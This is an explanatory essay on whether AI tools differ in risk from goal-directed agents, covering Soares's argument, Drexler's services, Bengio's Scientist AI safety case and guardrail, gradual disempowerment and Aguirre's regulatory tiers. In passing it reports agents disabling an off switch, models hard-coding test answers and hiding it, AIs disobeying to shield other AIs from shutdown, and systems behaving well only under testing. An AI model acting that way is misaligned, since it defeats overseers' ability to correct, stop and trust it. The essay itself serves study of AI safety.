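Gwern was right that developers would turn tools into agents once they could. They did so quickly, without any law or plan requiring it. People evidently found agents useful even while the agents were still poor at most paid work. In February 2026, action tools already made up 65% of downloads, although the best agents could complete only a few per cent of the projects in the Remote Labor Index.

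The prediction that people would leave the loop has only partly come true. *How are AI agents used?* cites a survey in which 68% of those deploying agents restricted them, typically allowing no more than ten steps before a person intervened. The calculation about the cost of mistakes would lead us to expect such limits on unreliable agents, and the survey predates the large improvements of 2026. Employers may relax these limits as agents improve, but probably at different speeds for different tasks. METR found that GPT-5, which had a horizon of a little over two hours, always succeeded on about a third of tasks near that length, always failed on another third, and was inconsistent on the rest. An employer who learned which tasks an agent reliably completed could stop checking only those tasks.

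It is harder to say whether agency has made AI more intelligent. Models have improved fastest at coding and mathematics, where reinforcement learning works well, which fits Gwern's view. But a model that has practised on mathematics problems can still be used only to answer questions, so the practice may have made it a better tool as well as a better agent. The usual comparisons between new agents and old chatbots don't separate the effect of acting from other improvements. A fair test would compare two copies of the best available model on the same problems, letting one act and limiting the other to giving advice that a person carries out.

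None of this shows that agentic AGI, in Herd's sense, is inevitable. Customers pay for agents that finish the tasks they set, and they gain nothing from an agent with aims of its own. The commercial pressure that Gwern describes is towards competence and independence. It may work against goals that nobody requested, because customers would object to an agent that pursued them.

However, customers want agents to take on longer tasks, and in the shutdown example the longer task made it worthwhile for the agent to disable the off switch. Agents work faster than people, so on a project that takes a person a month, there might be only a few days in which somebody could stop the agent. But if firms give agents responsibilities that last for months, such as running a supply chain, those agents will have long-term goals because their owners asked for them.

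## Can a highly capable AI be built without goals of its own?

Some researchers think that any AI capable of long, difficult work will have goals of its own, even if customers don't want it to. Nate Soares argues this in *Ability to solve long-horizon tasks correlates with wanting things* (2023).

### Does skill at hard tasks bring goals with it?

Soares uses "wanting" in a purely behavioural sense, close to goal-directedness: a system wants an outcome if it reliably brings that outcome about despite obstacles. Soares borrows an example from Yudkowsky. Nobody would say that a blender wants to blend apples, but if it spat out an orange, crawled to the pantry, filled itself with apples and plugged itself in, we might start to. The argument then runs roughly as follows:

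1. Long tasks in the real world run into obstacles that nobody foresaw.
2. A system that wanders off whenever it meets an obstacle will rarely finish, so a successful system has to keep returning to its target.
3. Returning to a target in this way is what "wanting" means here, so better performance on long tasks brings more wanting with it.
4. The target may differ from the one that the developers had in mind.
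5. To such a system, an attempt to shut it down is one more obstacle.

Persistent systems have an advantage on long tasks because small chances of failure compound. A system that recovered from each obstacle 90% of the time would finish only about 4% of projects with 30 obstacles.

Soares admits that skill and wanting seem linked almost by definition. A chess program wants checkmate in this sense, but nobody expects it to resist shutdown. The danger comes from the last two steps.

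Yudkowsky and Soares defend the fourth step in *Aren't AIs just tools?*, on the website for their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They argue that developers cannot get a docile tool just by wishing for one. They point to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a 2025 model that sometimes passed coding tests by returning the expected answers instead of solving the problem. Some users reported that it hid these cheats, though neither the users nor Anthropic had asked it to cheat.

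Agents have become much better at long tasks since 2023, and the first three steps have held up well. The agents that attacked Hugging Face, for example, were very persistent. *Precursors, Proxies, and Predictive Models for Long-Horizon Tasks* (2025) reports a correlation of 0.95 between agents' scores on a simple test of adaptability and their scores on SWE-bench, a coding benchmark. That result is preliminary, and capable models tend to do well on most tests, so the correlation doesn't show that adaptability makes long tasks possible.

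The evidence for the last two steps is mixed. Later versions of o3 increasingly sided with their grader, a target developers would not choose, but most models in the shutdown experiment usually did not resist.

The argument also leaves open which part of a system has to be persistent. A person could run a year-long project by describing each new obstacle to a language model and asking what to do next. Together they would keep pursuing the target, although the model would only be answering questions. Scaffolding software could take over the person's part. The combined system would still want the outcome in Soares's sense, but somebody would have chosen its target, unless the model had picked up another during training.

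A later review in the comments on Soares's essay lists three ways to avoid the danger. An AI could want to act with integrity more than it wants to finish its task. Developers could try to build an AI whose persistence never extends to deceiving people, which the reviewer considers sound in principle but doubtful in practice. Or people could choose not to build AI that carries out long tasks by itself.

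### Drexler's bounded services

The engineer Eric Drexler had already described a version of the third option in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019). He argued that AI could do nearly all intellectual work without any single system pursuing long-range goals. Many separate services would each perform a bounded task, such as translating a document, with limited resources and a definite end. The collection would be general because some services would develop new ones as people needed them. AI could speed up AI research in this way, without any system rewriting itself.

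A government that wants to build a railway could use one AI service to forecast passenger numbers, another to propose routes, and others to design the bridges or look for faults in the designs. People would choose between the proposals at each stage. The project might take ten years without any service running for more than a few days, and the ten-year goal would belong to the government. Drexler accepted that people could build general agents with long-range goals, but doubted that such agents would offer much that services could not.

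Some of this describes AI in 2026 fairly well. An agent usually works on a task a user has set and stops when it finishes or its budget runs out. AI also helps build new AI tools, in many organisations rather than inside one self-improving system.

However, developers found that one large model could translate, write code and plan, so many of today's services are the same model with different instructions rather than separate systems built for each job. This weakens a safeguard in Drexler's proposal, which relied partly on differences between systems to stop them from colluding. If one copy of a model checks another's bridge design, both may overlook the same fault. The Hugging Face agents cooperated, but nearly all were copies of one model, so their cooperation is weak evidence about whether more varied systems would collude.

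A model given only bounded tasks may still have a motive that extends across them, such as seeking reward in every task. Because agents are useful, customers increasingly give them whole projects rather than the separate pieces that Drexler described. AI could still be organised the way Drexler proposed, but only if people keep dividing up the work and making the choices between the pieces.

### Bengio's alternative

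Yoshua Bengio wants to change what training produces rather than how people divide up the work. In June 2025 he founded LawZero, a non-profit in Montreal, to build Scientist AI. LawZero started with $40 million from philanthropic backers, according to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?* (2026).

In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Bengio said that today's models pick up unintended goals in both main stages of training. They first learn to imitate human text, which reflects human drives such as self-preservation, and then learn through reinforcement to get results that people reward. As evidence that models pick up goals through imitation, he cited experiments in which AI systems disobeyed instructions to protect other AIs from shutdown. He saw no obvious way this would help a system earn reward, but people often protect others like themselves. In *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?*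 (2026), he describes that year's incidents as agents coordinating towards goals nobody had specified.

In 2025, Bengio and colleagues proposed Scientist AI, a system with two parts. A world model would generate theories to explain the data, and an inference machine would use them to answer questions with probabilities. They proposed using the system to help scientists, check the actions of AI agents, and help researchers build more capable AI safely. It could also design experiments by predicting what each one would reveal, without carrying them out.

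*The Scientist AI*, a later overview by Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues, describes the two parts as a generator and an estimator. The generator produces hypotheses and arguments, and the estimator estimates how probable they are. Only the estimator has to be neutral, much as a mathematician can check a proof without trusting whoever wrote it. The safety case that Bengio and colleagues published in July 2026 calls the estimator the "predictor". Given the statement "It will rain in Montreal on 1 January 2030", the predictor might return a probability of 5%.

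### How the predictor learns from text

An ordinary language model learns to continue text, so training it on thousands of pages containing the claim that the Earth is flat makes it more likely to repeat that claim. LawZero would first rewrite the training data to separate facts from claims, a step it calls contextualization. Direct measurements, proven theorems and the output of computer programs count as facts. Nearly everything else becomes a record that a certain source made a claim at a certain time, which can be true even if the claim is false.

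The predictor then has to explain these records. If a record contains a claim, the possible explanations must include that the claim is true. Others might be that the speaker was mistaken, joking or trying to sell something. A thousand more flat-Earth pages would give the predictor information about the people who write them, but need not change its estimate of the Earth's shape.

Training aims at the Bayesian posterior, the probability that each statement is true given all the data. Suppose there is a 20% chance that a new drug works. Its maker announces that it works, an announcement we would expect 95% of the time if the drug worked and 60% of the time if it didn't. An independent trial then finds that the drug works, a result we would expect 80% of the time if it did and 5% of the time if it didn't.

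```
start:               0.20 to 0.80                  = 20%
after announcement:  0.20 × 0.95 to 0.80 × 0.60    = 28%
after trial:         0.19 × 0.80 to 0.48 × 0.05    = 86%
```

The announcement makes little difference because the maker would probably have issued it anyway. Ten websites that copied it would add almost nothing. Exact calculations of this kind are impossible for all the statements in a large body of text, so the predictor would be a neural network that approximates them.

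Bengio and colleagues argue that this training goal makes the system safer as it gets more computing power, because there is a single best set of answers and more computing power brings the predictor closer to it. They contrast this with experiments in which current models became more prone to deception as developers trained them with more computing power. But if the data contain no evidence of a hazard, even the best answers the data support may underestimate it, and more computing power cannot fix that.

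The predictor also might not learn what "true" means outside mathematics and science. For questions about people's motives, the data consist almost entirely of claims, so it might learn to report what well-informed people would say. Bengio and colleagues expect it to learn what is true instead, because one fact can explain many separate claims. If a bridge has collapsed, the collapse explains the news reports, the traffic diversions and the engineers' emails. However, they list this expectation as an assumption to test, for example by checking whether the predictor gives consistent answers to paraphrases of a question and different answers to "X is true" and "someone said X". They also specify what the sorting step must do but do not provide a finished method for it.

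### Training that ignores consequences

Even an accurate predictor could have a reason to influence events. LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* gives the example of a Brazilian footballer who wants to predict his team's World Cup result. He could predict defeat and then play badly. A predictor might learn to do something similar if training rewarded it for forecasts that came true after people had read them.

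LawZero proposes consequence invariance, meaning that training never rewards the predictor for the effects of its answers. The predictor learns from a fixed set of data, and its score depends only on how well it explains that data. Developers cannot select the version that has the best effects on users, because that would also reward consequences. They may record what happened after an answer and include it in a later predictor's training data, but only as one more fact to explain.

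A predictor without goals of its own can still forecast consequences, including those of its own answers. For example, a weather model can predict that a storm warning will empty the beaches without preferring that outcome.

Bengio and colleagues also state the requirement mathematically. If two futures are equally likely given the past, swapping their labels should not change how training proceeds. In a simplified version of their example, a number starts at 0 and moves one step left or right each turn, and the published prediction affects which way it goes. To hold the number at 5, a predictor would have to push it right whenever it was below 5, including at 3 and −3. A predictor that treats left and right as mirror images cannot do this, because if it pushes right at 3, it must push left at −3.

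Such a predictor could still hold the number at 0, since pushing inwards from both sides is symmetrical. So the requirement excludes only some hidden goals. It also applies to the training process and doesn't guarantee that the finished predictor has the same symmetry. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that it would be hard to verify by observing a system's behaviour.

### The guardrail

A predictor with no interest in consequences would answer a question about making poison as readily as one about rain. The design therefore surrounds it with ordinary program code that decides whether to release each answer. In LawZero's example, a user asks whether certain steps would produce at least five grams of a deadly toxin:

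1. The predictor estimates that the steps have a 55% chance of working.
2. The code asks the predictor how likely serious harm would be if the user saw that answer. The estimate is 30%.
3. It asks how likely the same harm would be if the user saw no answer.
4. If releasing the answer would raise the risk too much, the code withholds it.

The safety case measures the increase in the odds of harm. If the risk were 1% without an answer and 30% with one, the odds would rise from 1:99 to 30:70, or about 42-fold. The developers decide what counts as harm and how large an increase to allow.

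Small increases in risk can compound. If each of 500 answers raises the odds of some disaster by 1%, and the effects multiply, together they raise the odds about 145-fold, even though every answer may have passed the check. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that their rule for single answers does not solve this. They assume that an ideal predictor behind the guardrail would keep the total risk below a separate limit, and say that anyone who deploys the system would have to show that this holds for their particular use.

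### What the theorem proves

The main theorem concerns the probability that training produces a dangerous predictor. A predictor is dangerous if using it behind the guardrail would raise the probability of a specified harm above the overall limit, compared with withholding every answer. The definition uses the ideal posterior to calculate the probability of harm, so it excludes dangers that nobody could have inferred from the data.

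The proof groups all possible predictors into bands according to how far their answers are from the ideal. R is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any band before training, when the network's settings are random. C is the most by which training can multiply that share within a band. The theorem then says:

```
chance that training produces a dangerous predictor ≤ C × R
```

If R were one in a trillion and training could multiply it by at most 1,000, the chance would be no more than one in a billion. If training could multiply it by a trillion, the upper limit would be 1, which is true of any probability. The theorem holds at every stage of training, so it would still apply if developers stopped training the predictor early.

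The proof takes only a few lines, because once we assume a limit on C, the rest is simple algebra. Whether the result is reassuring depends on the reasons for thinking that C and R are small, and Bengio and colleagues say that neither can be calculated directly in practice. The full safety case relies on these assumptions:

| Assumption | How it could fail |
|---|---|
| Training never rewards the effects of answers | Developers choose between versions by how users respond |
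| Dangerous predictors are rare in every band | One shared cause produces many harmful errors |
| Training does not favour them within a band | Something that training does favour happens to go with danger |
| The starting assumptions and the data are neutral | Someone selects data so that honest answers steer events |
| An ideal predictor behind the guardrail would be safe | The data do not reveal a hazard, or small risks add up |

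### Are dangerous predictors rare?

The case for a small R is that serious harm would require many errors that fit together. Bengio and colleagues imagine the predictor checking a mental-health chatbot's replies. Severely harming 100 healthy users might require the predictor to approve 100 harmful replies to each, or 10,000 in all. If the predictor had an independent 1% chance of making each error, the chance of making them all would be 10 to the power of −20,000. They offer this figure only to give a sense of scale, and the theorem does not assume independence.

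A smaller illustration, also with invented numbers, shows how much independence matters. Suppose some harm requires 20 errors, each with a probability of 0.1.

| How the errors arise | Chance of all 20 |
|---|---|
| Independently | 0.1 to the power of 20, or 10⁻²⁰ |
| All from one shared cause, which is present with probability 0.1 | 0.1 |

Even if a shared cause had only a one-in-a-million chance of being present, the total probability would be about one in a million, 100 trillion times the figure that assumes independence.

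It is plausible that an AI's errors share a cause, because the same network answers every question. For example, the network might learn too narrow a meaning of "harm" that includes injuries but not growing dependence on a chatbot. It would then underestimate the risks posed by thousands of replies, without any plan to do so.

Bengio and colleagues partly address this by requiring training to include a substantial share of questions about safety. A mistake that affected many of these questions would make the predictor visibly less accurate, and would tend to conflict with its answers to related questions. This should work against broad mistakes, but less well against a mistake that appears only in rare situations, because it would hardly affect the training score. In their appendix, they concede that dangerous predictors might not be rare if the harmful errors happened to be ones that training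 barely penalises.

Researchers cannot measure R by sampling either. In the most accurate bands, R refers to networks with random settings that already happen to give excellent answers, and nobody will ever find one by chance. The safety case includes a proposal to search for dangerous predictors among those with similar accuracy. Finding many would show that R is not small, but R might not be small even if the search found none.

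Bengio, in *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, argues that predictors with goals occupy an exponentially small part of the space of possible predictors. But accurate predictors are also exponentially rare, and training finds them, so rarity is reassuring only if training doesn't favor the dangerous predictors. Consequence invariance removes one way training could favor them, by not rewarding a predictor for influencing events. This makes the argument fairly persuasive that a predictor won't learn to deceive people because deception is rewarded, but less persuasive that it won't make many honest errors with a common source.

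A hidden goal could also persist in parts of the network that its explanations don't reflect. Bengio and colleagues accept that they have not fully solved this problem, which researchers call eliciting latent knowledge. They argue that a hidden goal could do serious harm only by distorting many safety answers, so their case again depends on how rare such patterns are.

### When a prediction changes the outcome

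Some forecasts affect whether they come true. Suppose an AI system forecasts whether a bank will fail. If the system publishes a 5% chance, customers stay calm and the chance of failure is 5%. If it publishes 90%, customers rush to withdraw their money and the chance becomes 90%. Each forecast would be accurate if published, so accuracy alone gives no reason to choose one over the other, even though the second makes the bank far more likely to fail.

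LawZero wants to keep that choice out of the predictor. The surrounding code has the predictor estimate the chance of failure if the system published 5%, then 10%, and so on. The code then searches for forecasts that would remain accurate after publication and chooses between them by a rule that people have written and inspected, such as preferring the one with the lowest risk of harm. The system as a whole still steers events a little, according to that rule.

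Sometimes no forecast is consistent. If drivers avoid a road whenever the forecast chance of a traffic jam is 50% or more, and jam it whenever the forecast is lower, every forecast will be wrong. The code would then output the forecast with the smallest error, or it could give no answer.

Another option in the 2025 proposal is to ask what would happen if the system did not exist or had no influence. That removes any reason for the system to steer events, but the answer may be wrong about the real world, where people do read the forecast. Both methods need reliable answers about situations that never occur, and Fornasiere and colleagues say that ensuring such accuracy is still an open problem.

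### What the safety case leaves out

LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) states that the safety case addresses one risk, that the predictor develops hidden goals. The safety case does not cover deliberate misuse, isolated honest mistakes or larger agents built on top of the predictor. The paper also does not say what might happen when several predictors interact or how to define harm, which it calls a very difficult question.

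The exclusion of agents matters most for Soares's argument, because a program like Tallinn's "master" could easily turn the predictor into an agent. Bengio told 80,000 Hours that he now intends to build such an agent because the world is demanding them. He hopes to give it similar guarantees with the same kind of mathematics.

Bengio also warned that an agent searching for effective actions may find ones that the guardrail wrongly rates as safe, much as people find prompts that get past a chatbot's safeguards. Part of his answer is to have the predictor estimate how reliable each of its answers is, so that the system can reject any action it cannot assess reliably. That helps only if the predictor can identify the questions it is likely to get wrong.

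*Some Thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI* objects that the consequences of success have not been thought through and that the proposal would run into the same kind of alignment failures as agentic AI. This is a fair worry about an agent that uses the predictor to pursue a badly chosen goal. But that agent's goal would be written in code that people could inspect, whereas a goal a model picked up in training might be hidden. An agent based on Scientist AI would want things in Soares's behavioural sense, but if the design worked, they would be things somebody had asked for.

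### What exists so far, and could it compete?

Scientist AI is still mostly a design. Fornasiere and colleagues describe ongoing work, including tests of each component at increasing scale. LawZero's research list includes an experiment in which existing language models detected changes researchers made to their internal activity, but the experiment did not test Scientist AI. Be Giant reported in November 2026 that LawZero planned to demonstrate its first working products in 2027, beginning with a guardrail for other companies' AI systems.

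Bengio believes the method need not cost more than current training and might produce more capable AI, according to Wiblin, who interviewed him. It can use the same kinds of network and original text. According to the safety case, sorting the text also loses no information, since a predictor with information about who said what could in principle still predict the next word.

However, this approach would probably require more computation. A developer would have to train a new model for the predictor, because the safety case rules out starting from an existing language model, which has already learned to imitate people. Each answer that passes through the guardrail also needs at least three estimates instead of one.

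The limit on reinforcement learning may be the larger handicap, because reinforcement learning has driven much of the recent progress in coding and mathematics. LawZero could add verified proofs and program results to the predictor's data, and the generator has more freedom because the predictor checks its output. Nobody has yet shown that this approach would match a model trained on millions of problems that learns directly from its successes.

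A predictor used as a guardrail would only need to recognise harmful actions, which may often be easier than planning them, so it would not have to match the agents it checked at every task. Companies could therefore adopt it without giving up the agents their customers want. But those agents would keep whatever goals their training had given them, and the predictor would have to improve as they became more capable.

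## Can AI with no goals of its own threaten humanity?

Even if Scientist AI worked perfectly and had no hidden goals, its users could still have harmful ones. If people could cause an existential catastrophe with tool AI alone, agency would not separate existential risks from ordinary ones.

An existential catastrophe has to be permanent. Humanity recovered from the Black Death, which killed a third of Europe, and from the 1918 flu, which killed 50 to 100 million people. Grey and Segerie consider a collapse without recovery to be possible but extremely unlikely. For tool AI to cause an existential catastrophe, something would therefore have to prevent recovery.

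### Misuse for mass harm

In general terms, the route from misuse to extinction has five steps:

1. A person or group wants to kill vast numbers of people.
2. AI provides expertise they lack, so a few people can do what once took a team of specialists.
3. They obtain the materials and equipment and do the practical work.
4. The attack gets past society's defences and spreads.
5. Nobody survives, or the survivors cannot rebuild.

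AI may be necessary only for the expertise, and a system that just answers questions could provide that.

Computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that the main defences against misuse should be outside the model. A request for a persuasive email doesn't show whether the user is selling shoes or stealing passwords. Attackers can also combine several answers that each look harmless. To prevent biological attacks, Narayanan and Kapoor would screen purchases of the necessary supplies.

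Even if most industries adopt AI slowly, this offers little protection against misuse. *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2026) acknowledges that an attacker doesn't have to reorganise a company before using a new tool. The danger depends on whether AI helps attackers more than defenders. Suppose three independent checks each stop 90% of attempts, so that one in 1,000 succeeds. If AI made attempts ten times as common, a fourth check of the same quality would cancel the increase. But if AI also helped attackers evade the checks, so that each stopped only 80%, eight in 1,000 attempts would get past the original three, and there would be 80 times as many successful attacks.

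Narayanan and Kapoor find some encouragement in cybersecurity. Early internet worms did billions of dollars of damage, and teenagers brought down major websites, but defenders adapted without restricting access to computers. That precedent is less reassuring for biology, where a similar period of adjustment could kill millions of people. Still, to cause extinction, even a pandemic far worse than any in history would have to reach almost everyone, including isolated communities, or leave the survivors unable to recover. Extinction through misuse is therefore possible in principle but much harder to cause than mass death.

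Screening purchases would also hinder an agentic AGI that needed the same supplies, but checking an AI for hidden goals would not stop a malicious person from using it.

### Power in a few hands

Karnofsky worried that someone might use a tool-AGI to take over the world. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) explains that rulers have so far depended on other people. States need citizens to work, pay taxes and serve in the army, so even autocrats need some popular support.

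A government or company with far better AI than its rivals might no longer depend on people's cooperation. It could first use AI to replace officials and workers, then soldiers and police. Strikes and mutinies would lose their force, and AI surveillance would make opposition harder to organise. Eventually the rulers could ignore everyone else. Grey and Segerie count a totalitarian regime that nobody can remove as an existential catastrophe, even if most people survive.

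This route explains permanence better than misuse does, because the technology that gives the rulers power also removes what brought down earlier tyrannies. But to last indefinitely, the regime would still have to survive its rulers' deaths, their quarrels over the succession, and foreign rivals that might develop equally good AI.

Tool AI in the strict sense leaves action to people, so it could replace a regime's planners, analysts and censors, but not its soldiers. Replacing soldiers would require agents that act for long periods without supervision, but these agents would need no goals beyond the ones the regime's rulers gave them. Aligning them with those rulers would make the regime stronger.

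Safeguards against AI with no goals of its own can conflict with safeguards against agentic AGI. To contain an uncontrollable AI, governments might allow only a few closely supervised developers to build the most capable systems. Narayanan and Kapoor object that this concentrates power. They favour competition and openly available models, but admit that these could make a superintelligent AI harder to control. They recommend pursuing these policies cautiously and being ready to change course.

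### Damage that builds up

*Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) distinguishes decisive from accumulative existential risk. A decisive catastrophe is an abrupt, large-scale event, such as a takeover by a superintelligent AI. In an accumulative one, many smaller disruptions weaken society until a further shock causes an irreversible collapse.

| | Decisive | Accumulative |
|---|---|---|
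| Where does it start? | With one misaligned superintelligence | With many AI systems that each do limited damage |
| How does it spread? | Quickly, into nearly everything society relies on | Through particular groups of connected systems |
| Why does it become catastrophic? | The AI keeps gaining power and nothing checks it | Disruptions reinforce one another and make recovery harder |
| What oversight does Kasirzadeh propose? | Central control, as with nuclear weapons | Regulators in each sector who share data, as in finance |

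Kasirzadeh illustrates the accumulative type with a scenario set in 2040. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, surveillance is widespread, and convincing fakes have made rational public debate almost impossible. An AI-driven cyberattack then cuts power on three continents. Markets crash, distrust hinders repairs, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

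The scenario includes both AI agents and tools, but it doesn't require any of them to pursue a long-range goal of its own. It does rely on people misusing AI to launch attacks and spread disinformation.

One objection is that civilisations have collapsed before without ending humanity's prospects. Kasirzadeh replies that the modern world is much more interconnected, citing COVID-19, which disrupted economies and supply chains everywhere. Interconnection explains how damage could spread but not why it would be permanent, and economies recovered from the pandemic. Narayanan and Kapoor consider accumulating harms extremely serious but unlikely to be existential.

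### How much agency does gradual disempowerment need?

Kulveit and colleagues offer a different reason why slow damage might be permanent: people could lose the means to reverse it. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Economies, states and cultures serve people fairly well, partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because these systems need human work.
2. AI becomes better or cheaper than people at almost everything, and organisations that refuse to use it lose to those that do.
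3. People earn less, so they have less influence as consumers and workers. States that tax AI profits instead of wages have less reason to listen to them.
4. Companies use their growing wealth to influence politics and culture, which weakens attempts to protect people's economic position.
5. People can no longer change the outcome, and may eventually be unable to meet their basic needs.

People could lose influence while getting richer. If their income doubled while the economy grew a hundredfold, their share of it would fall by 98%. Kulveit and colleagues call this relative disempowerment. It would become absolute if, for example, AI-run businesses bid up the prices of land and energy until people could no longer afford necessities.

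Kulveit and colleagues say none of this requires AI systems to coordinate or seek power. Tools could begin the process, since a firm could dismiss most of its staff and keep a few managers to approve what the AI recommends. The later steps need more agency, meaning that the AI acts without a person in between. Kulveit and colleagues expect firms to hand over decisions about investment and suppliers because close supervision would slow them down. They also suggest that some AI systems might effectively own themselves.

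This delegation determines who loses power. If human owners still decided what their AI systems were for, most people might lose their influence, but power would be concentrated among the owners rather than lost by humanity as a whole. For everyone to lose control, the owners would also have to become unable to direct their businesses, perhaps because firms that put their owners' wishes ahead of growth lost out to competitors. The AI systems might need only the narrow goals that firms gave them, while competition determined the direction of the economy as a whole.

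In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) objects that both Kasirzadeh and Kulveit and colleagues include feedback that makes matters worse but leave out feedback that would slow the process. In their scenarios, society moves towards disaster without meaningful opposition. Jedlička would expect political movements and serious conflict, perhaps before the most capable AI arrives. Kulveit and colleagues do consider resistance, but argue that companies would use their wealth to weaken it. Strikes also work only while employers need the strikers. Resistance would therefore be most effective early on, when the danger was least obvious, so much depends on whether people act on what they expect before the damage occurs.

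Making each AI system do what its owner intends would not solve this problem, since every firm could fully control its AI and still contribute to the outcome. Kulveit and colleagues call for ways to measure and protect human influence, but say nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping the process. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) likewise places most remedies outside the AI itself, in managing how society adopts AI and making sure people's needs are met.

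### Tools that bring dangerous agents sooner

Tool AI could also be dangerous by helping later agents plan. Early warnings about AI often assumed that the first agents with goals would be weak, giving people time to learn from their mistakes. Instead, developers first built language models that could plan and forecast but had no aims in the world. If someone then built an agent with long-range goals, it could consult those models and immediately have much better plans than it could make alone. This is the "planning overhang", by analogy with a hardware overhang, in which spare computing power is already available when a new kind of AI arrives.

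On this argument, improving tools can help future agents more than it helps people. A tool that plans at human level adds little to what people can already do, but it could add a great deal to an agent that plans badly. One proposed response is to develop agents sooner and slow down work on planning tools, so that the first agents have weaker tools to use.

Events since then have weakened the case for a large overhang. Developers quickly turned language models into agents that were still poor at most paid work, which has given people some time to study weak agents. But a sudden change is still possible if a highly capable model acquires long-term goals that earlier models lacked.

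AI can also speed up the research that produces better AI. *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Salvaggio, 2026) reports on a METR study that Anthropic commissioned. METR estimated that Anthropic's benchmark scores had improved as much in one year as they previously would have in two, and attributed 80% of the speed-up to AI help with coding. Without that help, the year would have brought about 1.2 years of progress at the old pace. METR stressed that the estimate was very uncertain, and Anthropic redacted the most useful evidence. The estimate also doesn't isolate the effect of AI used as a tool, because coding assistants such as Claude Code are agents.

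This route doesn't show that tools alone could cause an existential catastrophe, because the danger still comes from the agentic AGI at the end. The same safeguards would apply but would be needed sooner. Developers might also need to limit how they use even tools that work as intended in AI research.

### Can ordinary controls keep AI a tool?

Narayanan and Kapoor think people can keep control of AI even if its abilities keep increasing indefinitely. They distinguish capability from power, meaning the ability to change one's surroundings, and want to stop capable systems from gaining too much power. Their methods include audits, limits on access, automatic shut-offs and making actions reversible. They are skeptical of having a person approve every decision, because the reviewer may start approving everything without checking, or the firm may lose to a less careful rival.

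Narayanan and Kapoor also expect firms to benefit from being cautious. If a robot sent to buy paperclips stole them to save time, its owner would switch it off and redesign it long before giving it anything important to do. Adoption also takes time. Electric generators were in use for nearly 40 years before they did much for productivity, because factories had to change their layout and working methods first. Narayanan and Kapoor want regulation where firms can leave other people to bear the cost of accidents.

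The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disputes the claims that AI adoption will be slow and that control is sufficient without alignment. The paperclip example leaves out systems that recognise tests and behave well only during them. Testing can itself be dangerous, as the break-in at Hugging Face showed. Narayanan and Kapoor regard deception as an engineering problem, and note that developers can look for it by examining a model's internals and using other AI. Whether these methods are enough depends on how well they keep up with the systems they check.

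They have since stated more clearly what could change their view. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) defends the framework "unless and until" there is a break with the past, such as AI recursively improving itself. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) treat alignment as one of many defences and plan regular tests of whether agents can do open-ended AI research. In the first tests, expert reviewers clearly rejected the agents' papers. Better results would be an early warning that the break Narayanan describes might be coming.

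## Can laws and safety rules treat tools and agents differently?

The controls that Narayanan and Kapoor favour apply to all kinds of AI, but others want the law to encourage tools and hold agents back. The most detailed proposal comes from Anthony Aguirre, the physicist who heads the Future of Life Institute. In *Keep the Future Human* (2025), he argues that AI is most dangerous when it combines high autonomy, generality and intelligence, and that nobody should build full AGI until people know how to control it.

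### Three properties and five tiers

Aguirre defines a strong form of each property:

- **Autonomy:** the system performs, or "can easily be made to perform", long tasks or complex real-world actions without much human oversight. Driverless cars and trading bots qualify.
- **Generality:** it handles a wide range of tasks, including some that nobody trained it for, and can learn new ones. GPT-4 qualifies, but a driverless car does not.
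- **Intelligence:** it matches human experts at the tasks it does best or, if it is a general model, across a broad range of tasks. AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, qualifies, but GPT-4 does not.

The number of strong properties a system has determines what its developer must do. The requirements for the higher tiers include a safety case, a documented argument that the system is safe enough.

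| Tier | Which systems? | Before training | Before release |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Strong in none of the three | Nothing | Nothing |
| 1 | Strong in one | Nothing | Possibly a safety case, depending on risk and use |
| 2 | Strong in two | Register with a national authority | An approved safety case and independent audits |
| 3 | Strong in all three | Get a safety and security plan approved | A safety case that guarantees a limit on the risk of major harm, a kill switch that nobody can remove, and other protections |
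| 4 | Above either of two computing limits | Prohibited | Prohibited |

Aguirre calls for closing the "gates" to AGI, but the tiers do not ban it outright. A company could build a system with all three properties if the authority approved its plan and the system stayed below the computing limits. Aguirre expects heavy liability to deter companies from trying until they can make such a system controllable.

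The next table applies these definitions to four current systems. Most of the entries are inferences, and they ignore the computing limits.

| System | Autonomy | Generality | Intelligence | Tier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaFold | Weak | Weak | Strong | 1 |
| A driverless taxi | Strong | Weak | Strong if it drives as well as an expert | 1 or 2 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 as a chatbot without tools | Weak as sold, but easy to change | Strong | Probably strong | 2 or 3 |
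| A coding agent that uses Claude Fable 5.2 | Strong | Strong | Probably strong | 3 |

The chatbot uses the same model as the coding agent, and a little ordinary code can turn it into one, so it "can easily be made to" act autonomously. A strict reading puts it in tier 3, along with every other general model of similar ability, and the distinction between tools and agents then no longer separates general models from one another. A looser reading keeps the chatbot in tier 2 until a customer adds that code.

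Aguirre acknowledges in a note that it may be hard to build a highly general and capable system that nobody can easily make autonomous. One suggestion is to train models that are bad at planning, and another is to build oracles that avoid questions about what to do. Both would make the model less useful, since people often want help with plans.

### Liability and safe harbours

Regulation is slow. The European Union's AI Act came into force about three and a half years after it was proposed. Aguirre would therefore begin with liability, which legislators could change sooner.

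Under ordinary fault-based liability, an injured person has to show that a company was careless. Under strict liability, the company pays even if it was careful. US law already applies this rule to explosives and wild animals, and Aguirre would make it the default for systems with all three properties. Liability would also be "joint and several", so the injured person could claim the whole loss from any responsible company, and the responsible companies would then divide the cost among themselves. Executives could be personally liable for gross negligence, with criminal penalties in the worst cases.

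A company could return to fault-based liability through a "safe harbour" if it showed that its system was weak, narrow, passive or reliably controllable, or used no more than a tenth of the computing limits.

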